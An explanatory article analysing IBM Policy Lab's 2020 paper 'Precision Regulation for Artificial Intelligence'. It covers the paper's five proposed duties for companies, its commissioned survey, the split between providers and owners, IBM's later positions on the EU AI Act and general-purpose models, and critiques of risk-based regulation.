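# IBM Policy Lab's 2020 Paper "Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence"

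## What is the paper, and why did IBM publish it in January 2020?

*Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* is a short policy paper that the American computing company IBM published on 21 January 2020. Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc wrote the paper, which asks governments to regulate particular uses and users of artificial intelligence (AI), with stricter rules where the risk is greater, instead of regulating the technology as a whole. IBM called this approach "precision regulation". The paper lists five duties for companies, including appointing an official in charge of AI ethics and testing systems for bias, and asks governments to support them with agreed technical standards.

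The argument takes up three pages of the PDF, and two more describe the IBM Policy Lab, the new unit that issued the paper. Hagemann and Leclerc co-directed the Lab, one in Washington and the other in Brussels, and both belonged to IBM's government and regulatory affairs team. Hagemann had come from two think tanks, the Niskanen Center and the International Center for Law & Economics, and had published on "soft law", meaning guidance, codes and standards that lack the force of statute. Leclerc had represented the music industry in Brussels and then worked for the technology trade association Digitaleurope before joining IBM in 2015. The paper is therefore a company's policy position, from people whose job was to present that position to governments.

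The Lab had a soft launch in November 2019, according to VentureBeat. IBM formally launched it on 22 January, the day after the paper came out, when chief executive Ginni Rometty hosted a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Her guests were Joe Kaeser, who ran Siemens; Chris Liddell, a senior White House aide; and José Ángel Gurría, head of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). IBM's press release for the event, reproduced in MC Press Online's *Davos Panel Hosted By IBM CEO Ginni Rometty Explores Precision Regulation*, also proposes government "spot checks" on companies' testing of higher-risk uses, a proposal that does not appear in the paper.

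The paper exists in two slightly different versions. *IBM calls for precision regulation on AI* (Hagemann and Leclerc, 2020) preserves extracts from the first web version, in which IBM cites its support for the OECD's AI principles and quotes them on "responsible disclosure". In the later PDF, IBM adds the EU's principles and praises the focus on "transparency and trustworthiness in both". The headings of the duties and the requests to governments are almost the same.

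### From a "regulatory scalpel" to "precision regulation"

The idea is older than the paper and was not originally about AI. In November 2018 Rometty told senior EU officials in Brussels that a few large consumer platforms, which she did not name, had caused a crisis of trust in technology companies by mishandling personal data. She argued that governments should use "a regulatory scalpel, not a sledgehammer", and spare what she called the more responsible parts of the digital economy. According to Fortune's *A 'Trust Crisis'*, she included IBM's own line of business in those parts, arguing that "the power dynamic is very different" when businesses sell to other businesses. The Drum's *IBM chief Ginni Rometty calls for greater regulation of consumer tech giants* (2018) gives more of the speech, including her complaint that the dominant platforms shape public opinion more than newspapers or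 television ever did, yet face little liability.

The metaphor had acquired the name "precision regulation" by 10 July 2019, when IBM published a post by Hagemann on illegal online content, which Armijo (2023) cites under the title *A Precision Regulation Approach to Stopping Illegal Activities Online*. Hagemann defined precision regulation as laws "tailored to hold companies more accountable, without becoming over-broad or hindering innovation". He wanted to change Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the American law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. He proposed that a service keep this protection only if it took "reasonable care" to curb unlawful uses, a standard he took from a 2017 paper by Danielle Citron and Ben Wittes.

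Hagemann also argues in the post that the duty of reasonable care should bind only services that host information, make it public, and have both the means and the right to moderate it. Firms with a remote connection to the internet's "value chain" would have no such duty. The principle is sensible enough, since a duty achieves little if it falls on someone who cannot act on it. It also suited IBM. Insurance Journal's *IBM Joins Call to Trim Liability Shield for Google, Facebook* (2019) observed that the proposal would mostly affect social media platforms and change less for older technology companies such as IBM.

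IBM's Liam Benham explicitly linked the speech to the later term in an interview with Brunswick Group, a communications consultancy. He said precision regulation was warranted in some areas, gave platforms that tolerate illegal content as his example, and then repeated Rometty's line about the scalpel and the sledgehammer.

### The 2019 essay on facial recognition

The Policy Lab applied the term to AI in the month of its soft launch. In IBM's *"Precision Regulation" and Facial Recognition*, Hagemann and Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy officer, responded to a series of local bans on facial recognition. Dawn's *Face recognition tech should be regulated, not banned, says IBM* (2019) dates the essay to 5 November and notes that San Francisco and other cities had already moved to stop government bodies from using the technology.

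Montgomery and Hagemann began by dividing facial recognition into three kinds of system:

- **Face detection** finds a face in an image without working out whose it is. A city could use it to count pedestrians or estimate the size of a crowd.
- **Facial authentication** compares a face with a single stored profile, a "1-to-1" match. Phones unlock this way, and some airports board passengers with it.
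- **Facial matching** compares a face with a whole database, a "1-to-many" search. Police use it to look for suspects or missing children.

"Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence" uses this division to argue against blanket bans. A ban on "facial recognition" would treat a phone and a police body camera alike, although their possible harms differ greatly. It would also block harmless or valuable uses, such as quicker airport boarding and the identification of disaster victims, along with the dangerous ones. The paper instead recommends rules that depend on the use and the user.

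The argument is stronger against a general ban on the technology than against the bans cities were actually passing. Those bans applied to government use, as the essay acknowledges, so they already targeted one class of user. A supporter of the San Francisco measure could have called it precise. The two sides disagreed about whether police and other public bodies should have the technology at all, and a preference for targeted rules does not settle that question.

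Montgomery and Hagemann accepted that some uses "must be off-limits", naming mass surveillance and racial profiling. They held suppliers responsible for keeping matching systems away from governments with a record of human rights violations. They did not say how to distinguish ordinary police matching from mass surveillance, which a law would have to do.

For the remaining uses they made three proposals. An organisation that deploys facial recognition should generally obtain a person's consent before using it to authenticate their identity. A social media platform would need an express opt-in before scanning uploaded photographs for a user's face, while a shop sign that reads a passer-by's age, gender or expression would need only a clear notice, so that people could walk away. Such a sign doesn't fit well into any of the three categories, because it does more than detect a face but doesn't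 identify anyone. They also wanted the US Commerce Department to add facial recognition, especially one-to-many matching, to its export control list of goods with both civilian and military uses. Finally, the Justice Department or state attorneys general would order police forces to disclose their use of the technology in regular public reports, with human checks at suitable points in an investigation.

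Like the 2020 paper, the 2019 essay rejects a single rule for a whole technology, emphasises disclosure, and places some duties on the organisation that deploys the technology. The essay is firmer in one respect, because it names uses that no society should allow. IBM left the general-purpose facial recognition market later in 2020.

### The policy setting and the meaning of "risk-based"

When Hagemann and Leclerc wrote that it was "past time to move from principles to policy", governments on both sides of the Atlantic were starting to make that move. The OECD had adopted its AI principles in 2019. On 7 January 2020 the White House released a draft memo on AI regulation for federal agencies. Drozdiak (2020) reported in *A.I. needs to be regulated* that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, said in Brussels on 20 January that there was "no question" that AI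 needed regulation, and called for proportionate rules, aligned between the United States and Europe.

The European Commission, meanwhile, was drafting a white paper, a document that sets out options before a legislative proposal. A leaked draft listed five options, including voluntary labelling and mandatory requirements for high-risk applications, and the Commission was also considering a temporary ban on facial recognition (Stolton, 2020, *Commission considers facial recognition ban in AI 'white paper'*). The draft's "high-risk sectors" included healthcare and transport (Drozdiak, 2020, *Europe is mulling tough new limits on the use of facial recognition*). In a version dated 21 January, the day IBM published its paper, the Commission had dropped the ban but kept the obligations for high-risk systems (Agence Europe, *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition*).

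Almost everyone in this debate favoured a "risk-based" approach. Risk usually means how likely a harm is combined with how bad it would be, and a risk-based rule sets stricter requirements for riskier activities. The alternative is to regulate a technology for the worst it could do, wherever and however people use it. If two programs share most of their code but one ranks films and the other ranks mortgage applicants, a risk-based regulator would leave the film program largely alone. Hagemann and Leclerc asked for oversight based on "the severity and likelihood of potential harms" from the end use and the user.

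However, the phrase covered quite different policies. In the White House draft, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), Russell Vought, then acting head of the White House budget office, used it mainly to help agencies decide whether to act at all. They need not mitigate every foreseeable risk, he wrote. They should separate acceptable risks from those that threaten unacceptable harm, or harm whose expected costs exceed the expected benefits, and consider new regulation only once they had found it necessary. The American Action Forum approvingly called this a light-touch approach in *Trump Administration Outlines Approach to Regulating AI* (2020). The Commission's draft leaned towards binding law for the high-risk group. IBM's proposal fell somewhere between the two. Every company that provides or owns an AI system would assess the system's potential for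 harm, and the company's duties would grow with the risk.

Vought also limited the memo to "narrow" AI, which learns to do specialised tasks in one domain, and excluded "more theoretical" systems that could work across many domains. IBM's framework likewise starts from a system's intended use, which is easy to state for a mortgage model but much harder for a model with no single purpose.

### Why IBM wanted rules

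Chris Padilla, IBM's vice president for government and regulatory affairs, explained the company's motive to Bloomberg. If companies refused all regulation or simply waited, he said, "the chances are higher that governments will react to something that happens", leading to "more of a prescriptive, top-down regulation". *The next frontier in tech policy* (Brody and Carville, 2020) reports that IBM hoped for rules stricter than industry would write alone and looser than governments might impose. The warning example was Facebook, whose users' data had reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica without their knowledge. Padilla thought that AI had not yet had a scandal of that kind, so it was not too late to try a cooperative approach.

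By January 2020, IBM had been working with the Trump administration on AI regulation since the previous summer and had advised a European expert committee that recommended avoiding unnecessarily prescriptive rules. A paper published in late January could still reach the European Commission before it released its AI white paper, due in mid-February. In TechTarget's *IBM's Policy Lab calls for AI regulation*, Hagemann said IBM planned to work with the Commission on its proposals over the following six months.

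IBM also had a commercial interest in regulation. It had staked its future on AI and cloud services, and as of its most recent results, its sales had fallen for five quarters in a row. Its customers were mainly other businesses, and Hagemann said that they would be slow to adopt AI as a core part of their operations unless they trusted it. Rules could help build that trust. Padilla added that complying with standards might become a selling point and perhaps reduce a company's legal liability. Rules that apply to specific uses of AI also suit a supplier like IBM, because much of the duty then falls on the customer who chooses the use. These interests do not make the proposals wrong, but they help explain why IBM preferred this form of regulation to others.

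### The survey

IBM also claimed public support. The paper includes results from a poll IBM commissioned, published as Morning Consult's *Technology Regulation, Climate Change, and AI* (2020). In the poll, 62% of Americans and 70% of Europeans preferred precision regulation of technology, fewer than 10% in either region wanted "broad regulation", and 60% of Americans and 70% of Europeans supported regulating AI.

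The survey methods look ordinary. Morning Consult questioned 3,259 adults online in the United States, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom between 8 and 13 January 2020, and weighted the answers to match each country's population. It reported a margin of error of three percentage points for the American figures and two for the European ones.

The weakness is in the main question, which asked respondents to choose between two ways of regulating technology in general. It described precision regulation as an approach that "carefully targets policy to address harmful uses of technology" and broad regulation as one that "bans the use of the entire technology". A person who wanted a strict general law on AI, covering every developer but banning nothing, could pick only IBM's option or "don't know". 31% of Americans and 21% of Europeans said they did not know or were not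 sure. Hagemann and Leclerc quote the percentages without the definitions, so a reader of the paper alone would naturally take "broad regulation" to mean wide-ranging rules and conclude that hardly anyone wanted them.

A sponsor's survey can still be sound evidence on the question respondents were asked. This one shows that few people in these seven countries wanted to ban whole technologies, but it cannot show that they preferred IBM's framework to a comprehensive statute, licences for developers or a ban on particular uses, because Morning Consult did not offer those options. Pollsters can instead ask how much more or less regulation people want. In YouGov's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), a later poll of 1,043 American adults, 20% wanted much more regulation of the technology industry, 38% somewhat more and 20% no change.

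The answers on specific measures are perhaps more useful. About a week before IBM published the paper, Morning Consult asked about five proposals that closely match its five duties. Across both regions, 71% supported assessing a technology's potential for harm, and the same share wanted systems to explain their decisions. Testing for bias and security had 70% support, and telling people when AI is in use had 69%. A designated official for trustworthy AI, the first duty on Hagemann and Leclerc's list, had the least support, at 63%. The questions did not mention costs, which tends to raise support for almost any proposal.

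## What would the paper require of companies and governments?

Hagemann and Leclerc begin with three general aims, which they call pillars. They then list five duties for companies and three requests to governments.

The first pillar is accountability, in proportion to the application's risk and the organisation's role in providing, developing or operating it. The second is transparency about where and how a company uses AI, and why a system reaches a particular conclusion. The third combines fairness with security. Companies would test for bias before deployment and "as appropriate" afterwards, especially where a system makes automated decisions or carries high risk.

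### The initial risk assessment

A company would first assess a system briefly, considering what it is for, who will use it, how much that person will rely on it, and how much it does without human involvement. The last two factors overlap, because a decision is automatic in practice if a clerk can overrule the system's recommendation but never does.

If this first assessment suggests a higher risk, the company would carry out a more detailed one. For some low-risk systems, a brief one would be enough.

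Hagemann and Leclerc give no scale, weights or threshold for "high risk". It is therefore unclear how a company should rate a system that scores high on one factor and low on another, such as a program that suggests cancer diagnoses to a doctor who makes the final decision.

The word "end-user" is also ambiguous. In a bank, the loan officer uses the scoring system, while the applicant suffers if the score is wrong and may never see the system. Hagemann and Leclerc use "end-user" and "consumer" almost interchangeably in their passage on explanations, so a company could take the question about reliance to refer to either person.

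### The five duties

**1. Companies would designate a lead AI ethics official.** This person would be responsible for internal guidance and compliance, including any ethics board that oversees risk assessments and efforts to reduce harm. Hagemann and Leclerc do not say whom the official should report to or whether the official could stop a product. The official's influence would depend largely on the power each company granted. At IBM that power was apparently real. Montgomery (2023), in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company's ethics board, which she co-chaired, had been central to IBM's withdrawal from general-purpose facial recognition.

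**2. Apply different rules to different risks.** The company would carry out the risk assessment. For high-risk uses, it would also document the process in detail, make it auditable and keep the records for a minimum period, which the paper does not specify.

**3. Don't hide your AI.** Companies would tell consumers and business customers what an AI system is for, but would not have to reveal source code, trade secrets or other intellectual property. Someone who learns that a program is assessing them can ask questions or complain, but cannot check how the program works. Low-risk and benign applications might not need this disclosure.

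**4. Explain your AI.** Any system whose decisions or recommendations could significantly affect individuals should be able to explain how and why it reached a particular conclusion. Companies would keep audit trails for their input and training data, and publish documentation that consumers can understand. The documentation would cover confidence measures (the system's estimate of how likely its output is to be correct), error analysis (how often and where the system goes wrong) and "procedural regularity", which roughly means whether the system treats every case by the same procedure.

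The proposed measures fall short of this aim. A rejected borrower wants to know why the bank turned down their application, but an error rate describes how the system performs over thousands of cases. A record of the training data doesn't give the reason either, although it might help an investigator find it. CIO Dive pointed out at the time that explainability already featured in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law.

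**5. Test your AI for bias.** All organisations that develop or deploy a system would share responsibility for testing its fairness, robustness and security before and after release, and for fixing the problems they find. Owners, meaning the organisations that train or run the model, would also have to ensure its use complies with laws on discrimination, privacy, employment and other sensitive matters. In many cases they would continue to monitor the model, because a system that keeps learning can develop faults it did not have at launch.

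Hagemann and Leclerc do not choose a measure of bias. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring algorithms, describes a common one from American employment practice. Under the "four-fifths" rule of thumb, an investigator divides the selection rate of the less successful group by that of the more successful one. If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 0.35/0.50, or 0.7. This is below 0.8, so the tool deserves a closer look.

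The ratio is easy to calculate, but it does not measure whether the tool picks good employees. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected 44 published reports of audits under the New York law and note that some of the auditors do not regard these audits as full evaluations of the tools.

### What governments would do

Hagemann and Leclerc first ask governments to designate or recognise existing "co-regulatory" bodies, through which public authorities and industry develop standards together. Their examples are the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States and CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards. These bodies would bring interested parties together to write definitions, benchmarks and frameworks, ideally ones that countries around the world would recognise. Hagemann also told TechTarget that the Policy Lab was seeking industry support for standards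 through the International Organization for Standardization and CEN, another European committee.

These standards would have to supply much of what is missing from the five duties, including the measure of bias. Setting them is hard because some of the choices are political. Two reasonable definitions of fairness can conflict, and experiments can't settle which one a society should prefer. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argues that risk regulation can make such policy decisions look technical. She makes the point about an early draft of the EU's AI Act, which would have left contested decisions to private standards bodies.

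The second request partly answers that concern. Governments would help pay for testbeds, controlled environments in which people from different fields work out how to evaluate the accuracy, fairness, security and other qualities of AI systems. Hagemann and Leclerc ask for support so that affected communities and organisations serving minorities can take part. These groups would then have a say in the evaluation criteria, though not necessarily in the decision on the final standard.

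Finally, governments would encourage companies to adopt recognised standards and certification voluntarily. One possible incentive is a liability safe harbour, which would protect a company from some legal claims. The level of protection would depend on whether and how the company complied with the standards and obtained certification.

The case for a safe harbour is that a company that tests for bias may produce evidence against itself. According to *Null Compliance*, for example, an employer that ignores New York's law risks a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year in penalties, while a discrimination case can cost far more. Publishing a poor audit result might invite such a case, and no federal body has offered to protect employers that publish, so some may prefer not to find out whether they have a bias problem.

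A safe harbour would weaken that motive, but people harmed by a certified system could lose part of their claim to compensation. Lawsuits also reveal information that regulators have missed, which Kaminski considers important for keeping rules up to date. Whether a safe harbour is worthwhile depends on how demanding the standard is and which claims the protection covers, and Hagemann and Leclerc specify neither.

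### An illustration: a credit score and a restaurant chatbot

The 2020 paper contains no example that follows one system through the whole process. In her 2023 testimony, Montgomery contrasted a chatbot that recommends restaurants with systems that support decisions on credit, housing or employment. The table below applies the 2020 text to two invented systems based on that contrast. The first scores loan applicants for a bank, which rejects everyone below a certain score without human review. The second is a chatbot on a city guide's website that suggests places to eat.

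| | Credit-scoring system | Restaurant chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Deciding who can borrow | Suggesting where to eat |
| Reliance | High: the bank acts on the score | Low: diners can ignore the advice |
| Automation | High: some rejections involve no human | The chatbot answers alone, but the diner decides |
| Likely rating | High risk | Low risk |
| Ethics official | Required | Required, since the duty falls on the company |
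| Assessment | Detailed, documented, auditable and retained | A brief appraisal |
| Disclosure | Tell applicants that AI scores them, and for what purpose | Possibly none |
| Explanation | Reasons for the decision, with data trails and error analysis | Probably none |
| Bias testing | Before and after launch, with continued monitoring | Some testing, on a lighter scale |

The credit system would trigger all five duties in full. This seems right, and the bank would have little room to argue otherwise.

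The chatbot's owner might not have to tell people that they were talking to a machine, even though the relevant duty is headed "Don't hide your AI". IBM later took a firmer line when Montgomery told the senators that no one, anywhere, should be tricked into interacting with an AI system.

The low rating also depends on people using the chatbot as intended. A diner with a severe nut allergy might ask which dishes are safe and trust the answer. The potential harm would then be much greater, although the software and its stated purpose would be the same. A careful company would anticipate this, but one that assessed only the stated purpose could miss it.

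### What the text leaves open

Hagemann and Leclerc call for a move from principles to policy, but near the end of the paper they write that governments can encourage good bias testing "without creating new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements", by relying on agreed definitions, best practices and global standards. These statements don't quite contradict each other, because a government that recognises a standard and rewards companies for following it has a policy, even if it has passed no new law on AI. The second statement also concerns only bias testing, and elsewhere Hagemann and Leclerc favour "requiring disclosure" from many companies.

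A legislator would struggle to turn the paper into a bill because it is often unclear what would be mandatory. Disclosure sounds compulsory, but testing seems to depend on incentives. Hagemann and Leclerc repeatedly write "should" about the ethics official, the risk assessment and the explanations, without saying whether the law would require them.

*Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* names no regulator and proposes no penalties. It would require assessments of high-risk systems to be auditable, but would not require anyone to audit them. Montgomery (2023), in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, later told senators that IBM wanted existing agencies with technical expertise to enforce the rules. The company opposed a private right of action, which would let individuals sue under the rules, and wanted federal law to override state laws on the same subject. Her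 earlier testimony had also called for clear guidance on which uses are high-risk and for mandatory impact assessments in those cases. Cox (2025), in *Testimony of David Cox*, repeated the proposal to use existing regulators to a Senate subcommittee on behalf of IBM's research division.

Under the 2020 paper, the company also makes the first rating of its system's risk. This is practical because the company usually knows the most about its system, and no agency could examine every AI product in advance. But the rating determines how much work the company has to do, so the company has an incentive to choose a low one.

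New York City's experience suggests that this matters. Its law, in force since July 2023, is stricter than IBM's framework in some respects, because employers must commission an independent bias audit every year and publish the results. However, the law covers a hiring tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, for example because the employer gives its score more weight than any other criterion. Two employers could therefore use identical software, and only one would need an audit. *Null Compliance* reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to job seekers.

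The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. The study's title refers to the fact that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart. Weak enforcement may also have contributed. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller concluded that the city's enforcement was "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Outsiders would know even less under IBM's framework, because companies would not have to publish their assessments.

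Finally, the paper does not list forbidden uses. Hagemann and Leclerc insist that anti-discrimination law should apply whether a human or a machine makes the decision, but they do not propose to ban anything that the law already allows. The Policy Lab's essay on facial recognition went further two months earlier. So did a later article by two IBM employees, Dortch and Hobson, who called for universal limits to prevent the use of high-risk AI for mass surveillance, racial discrimination and human rights violations. IBM was evidently willing to support prohibitions, which makes their absence from its general framework harder to explain.

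### Should anyone use the system at all?

Kaminski's wider criticism of risk regulation in *The Developing Law of AI* (2023) is directly relevant to this omission, although she was writing about laws and official guidance, not IBM. She accepts that risk regulation suits AI in several ways, partly because the harms are often widespread and an injured person may find it hard to prove what caused them. But she objects that regulators who take this approach usually assume that people will use the technology and that all that remains is to fix it. She calls this tendency "techno-correctionism", a term she borrows from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin.

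Facial recognition is her main example. An agency can measure how often a system misidentifies people and demand a lower error rate, but it cannot easily measure what happens to a city when the police can follow anyone through the streets. The agency will therefore tend to focus on reducing errors, and a more accurate system may make the surveillance worse.

The closing paragraph of the 2020 paper closely fits Kaminski's description. Hagemann and Leclerc write that human bias is hard to correct, whereas bias in an AI system may be a matter of finding and fixing "statistical failures in the model". Kaminski thinks the problem can lie in the facts themselves. If the police once arrested people for minor drug offences in some neighbourhoods and ignored the same offences elsewhere, a model trained on the convictions will reproduce that policy even if it fits the data accurately.

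She also discusses hiring programs that supposedly read an applicant's personality or emotions, which she regards as unscientific and would ban. A program that gave out scores at random would pass a bias test, since random scores favour no group in the long run. Its owner could also appoint an ethics official, disclose the program's purpose and file a detailed assessment. An honest error analysis would probably expose the problem, but none of the five duties clearly requires the owner to withdraw the program.

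Hagemann and Leclerc argue that no single set of rules can suit every industry that uses AI, and that a risk-based approach allows gradual changes to existing rules. By the same logic, legislators should decide whether to permit AI one use at a time. They can already do this in the laws on lending, employment or policing, where they understand the stakes, and they can tighten those laws as evidence of harm accumulates. An early ban would rest on guesses about a changing technology and might prevent uses that turn out to be valuable. The academic paper *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) also recommends regulating use cases and impact instead of technical specifications.

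This is a good answer to the charge that risk-based rules leave no room for prohibitions. A framework that sorts AI by use could easily include a category for banned uses, and Kaminski herself notes that the draft EU law had one. The answer is less convincing as a defence of what IBM published, because gradual change works only if someone outside the company sees the evidence and has the power to act on it. Otherwise the light first version may become permanent, as Kaminski fears.

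Hagemann had recognised the need for such a person or body before he joined IBM. In American Action Forum's *What Policymakers Need to Know About “Soft Law”*, he defended flexible guidance, arguing that regulators tend to prepare for the last problem instead of the next one. But he also relied on government agencies keeping their oversight powers as a "backstop" against serious abuses. The 2020 framework is flexible but does not specify which agency would provide that backstop.

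## Who is responsible, the firm that builds an AI system or the firm that uses it?

Several companies may contribute to an AI system before it affects anyone. For example, one writes the software tools, another trains a model with them, and a third uses the model to screen job applicants. In its 2020 paper, IBM proposes dividing responsibility according to who "has better control" over protecting privacy and civil liberties and preventing harm in a given context.

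Hagemann and Leclerc support this idea by quoting the OECD's recommendation that governments support an "agile transition" from research and development to deployment and operation. The quoted sentence separates these stages, but it is about moving quickly between them and does not mention accountability. Hagemann's 2019 proposal on illegal online content is a closer precedent, since it would have placed a duty of care only on services able to moderate what they host.

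### Providers and owners

Hagemann and Leclerc distinguish two roles. A "provider" contributes research, tools or application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program use another. An "owner" trains, manages, controls, operates or owns a model in commercial use. One company can be both. The five duties apply to them as follows.

| Duty | Provider (IBM's sense) | Owner (IBM's sense) |
|---|---|---|
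| Ethics official | Appoints one | Appoints one |
| Risk assessment | Carries one out | Carries one out |
| Disclosure | Shared, with no stated division | Shared, with no stated division |
| Explanation | Keeps audit trails for its data | Keeps audit trails and publishes documentation that people can understand |
| Testing | Tests before and after release, and fixes problems | Does the same, ensures that the use is legal and, in many cases, keeps monitoring the model |

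The owner's additional duties make sense when, for example, a software company sells a bank a general toolkit and the bank uses it to train a credit-scoring model on its own loan records. The software company is the provider and the bank is the owner. Only the bank knows what is in the records, where it sets the cut-off and what happens to people who fall below it, so it is in the best position to monitor the results and comply with lending law.

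The two roles do not match the split between building and using, because training a model is part of building it but makes a company an owner. If the software company trained the scoring model and ran it for the bank over the internet, it would be both provider and owner. The bank would arguably be an owner too, since it controls how the model is used on loan applicants. Both companies would then have to monitor the model, and Hagemann and Leclerc offer only the general principle of control for dividing that work.

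In European law, "provider" means nearly the opposite of what it means in IBM's paper. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines the provider of an AI system as the party that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" is an organisation or person that uses a system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The bank that trains its own model is an owner in IBM's terms, but both provider and deployer under the Act. The company that sold the toolkit is a provider in IBM's terms, but would usually not be the provider of the bank's system under the Act.

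### IBM's 2021 submission on the draft AI Act

In April 2021, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a bill against which IBM could test its division of responsibility. In its submission to the Commission, IBM supported the risk-based design and the idea of regulating uses instead of the technology. It also went further than the 2020 paper by supporting the draft's bans on certain practices and the rule that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system.

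IBM's main worry was that the Act might treat it as the provider, in the EU sense, of systems its customers had built. It said that many of its products, such as Watson Studio, a workspace for data scientists, are general-purpose tools and APIs that customers use to train systems on their own data. IBM asked the Commission to exclude such "building block" tools from the definition of an AI system, and to state that anyone who trains or modifies an existing system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. It also proposed a new clause under which suppliers of software, components, pre-trained models, data and network services "should not be considered providers".

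IBM presented these changes as clarifications. Article 28 of the draft already made a company responsible if it turned a tool into a high-risk system, and a recital in the explanatory preamble expected toolmakers to cooperate. IBM also pointed out that roles in the industry vary. Either a developer or its customer may choose a system's purpose, and an integrator may combine tools from several vendors. Either the original developer or a later user may be the right party to test for bias, depending on how the system responds to new data.

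This is a good reason to assign duties case by case, according to control, but IBM's clause would have exempted whole classes of supplier in advance. The exemption is reasonable for a toolkit but harder to defend for a pre-trained model, because the supplier has chosen the data and fixed much of the model's behaviour before the customer receives it. Under the 2020 paper, a company that trained a model for commercial use was an owner, and even a provider was supposed to assess risk and test for bias. IBM was asking Brussels to expect less of upstream companies than IBM's own framework did, although the paper had not clearly made those duties compulsory.

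IBM also wanted the definition to cover only software whose outputs the developer cannot fully predict, so that the Act would not apply to ordinary programs such as satellite navigation. The worry was fair, but this limit fits poorly with regulating software by how it is used. A fixed scoring formula for rejecting loan applicants is entirely predictable, yet it can do as much harm as a model that learns from data.

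IBM objected that the draft classed all human resources applications as high-risk, and asked for distinctions by use. Precision regulation would suggest the same, since software that schedules interviews is less dangerous than software that rejects candidates. IBM did not say which applications should remain in the high-risk class.

IBM's other requests, like the 2020 paper, relied on standards and protected trade secrets. IBM called the requirement that data be "free of errors" impossible to meet and proposed that companies vet their data "in accordance with industry standards". It wanted the Commission to write its own technical specifications only if standards bodies had tried and produced something inadequate. It also asked the Commission to delete a provision that would let market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, request source code. IBM argued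 that this access would endanger trade secrets and that the authorities didn't need it for their work.

### Models with no single purpose

The Commission's draft defined high-risk AI by its use. A model with no predetermined use did not qualify, so its developer was exempt from the documentation duties and other requirements. Kak, Myers West, Hanna and colleagues (2023) criticized this exemption in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, published that April, when ChatGPT and its rivals were drawing wide public attention. More than 50 institutions and individuals signed it, according to the AI Now Institute, a policy research group whose staff helped lead the work.

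The argument depends on what a downstream company can fix. A model may have picked up biased views from its training data, or memorised people's phone numbers and medical documents. Those flaws remain whether a customer uses the model to screen CVs or to write poems. Usually only the developer can examine the training data or find the gaps in the original testing. Kak and colleagues therefore wanted developers to answer for their data and design choices, and downstream companies to answer for the context in which they apply the model. This is close to IBM's principle of control, but it places heavier duties on developers.

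Kak and colleagues also opposed a compromise from the EU Council, which represents the member states' governments. It would have let a developer avoid its duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had sufficient reason to expect misuse. They thought large developers would use this as an escape clause, leaving liability with smaller companies that had less money and less access to the model.

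Their claim that downstream companies cannot effectively reduce these risks is probably too strong. A company can filter phone numbers out of a model's answers and measure bias in its own product's decisions. Still, every company would have to do this separately, and none could remove the problem from the model itself.

Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, raised a more basic difficulty when she told Perrigo (2023), in *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules*, that large language models "don't have an inherent use case" and that even their creators do not know everything they can do. A law that classifies AI by use, as IBM's framework does, cannot classify such a model until someone applies it to a particular task.

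Software companies drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. According to Perrigo, Google told EU officials in 2022 that general-purpose systems are "purpose neutral" and so not high-risk in themselves. An industry letter co-signed by Microsoft argued that developers could not predict every product their customers would build. In September 2022, the Business Software Alliance (BSA) led a joint statement urging the EU to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI and keep a "balanced allocation of responsibilities".

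Trade associations issued that statement, so IBM's connection to it is indirect. Espinel (2023), BSA's chief executive, listed IBM as a BSA member in congressional testimony a year later, and Leclerc was chairing BSA's policy committee for Europe, the Middle East and Africa when he co-wrote the 2020 paper. IBM may not have agreed with every line of the statement, but its position is much like the one in IBM's 2021 submission.

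The industry argument that a developer cannot foresee every use of its model supports a narrower exemption than the one companies wanted. It would make it unfair to hold the developer responsible for a bank's lending policy. But even without knowing what customers plan to build, a developer can check whether its model reveals medical records.

### IBM's answer after ChatGPT

Montgomery defended precision regulation before the US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. She said a wrench can help assemble a desk or an aeroplane, but the rules for those products depend mainly on their use, not on the wrench. She called it "a serious error" to abandon the risk-based approach because of generative AI and regulate the technology apart from its applications.

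The analogy works for simple tools, because an aircraft manufacturer can inspect a wrench and the wrench's maker has little influence over how the aircraft flies. But a language model's developer shapes much of what its customers' products do, in ways those customers may be unable to check.

Montgomery's proposals went further than the analogy suggests. She asked Congress to make developers disclose technical information about a model's development, performance and training data. IBM already produced "AI Factsheets" for its clients, which she compared to nutrition labels. The 2020 paper had not asked developers to publish details of their training data. A duty to describe a model can apply before anyone has chosen a use for it, so such a duty regulates the technology to some extent. For high-risk uses, she left continued monitoring to the companies that deploy the system, much as Hagemann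 and Leclerc had left it to owners.

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, later argued that both "AI creators and deployers" should be accountable for harm. Under this approach, an employer that uses AI could not claim immunity from discrimination charges, and a developer whose financial algorithm promotes fraud would be liable. He cited Section 230 as a warning against another broad legal shield that protects companies whether or not they take reasonable care. The Daily Tribune (2025), a Philippine newspaper, reported the same position in April. His position is compatible with the 2020 paper's conditional safe harbour, but the emphasis is noticeably different.

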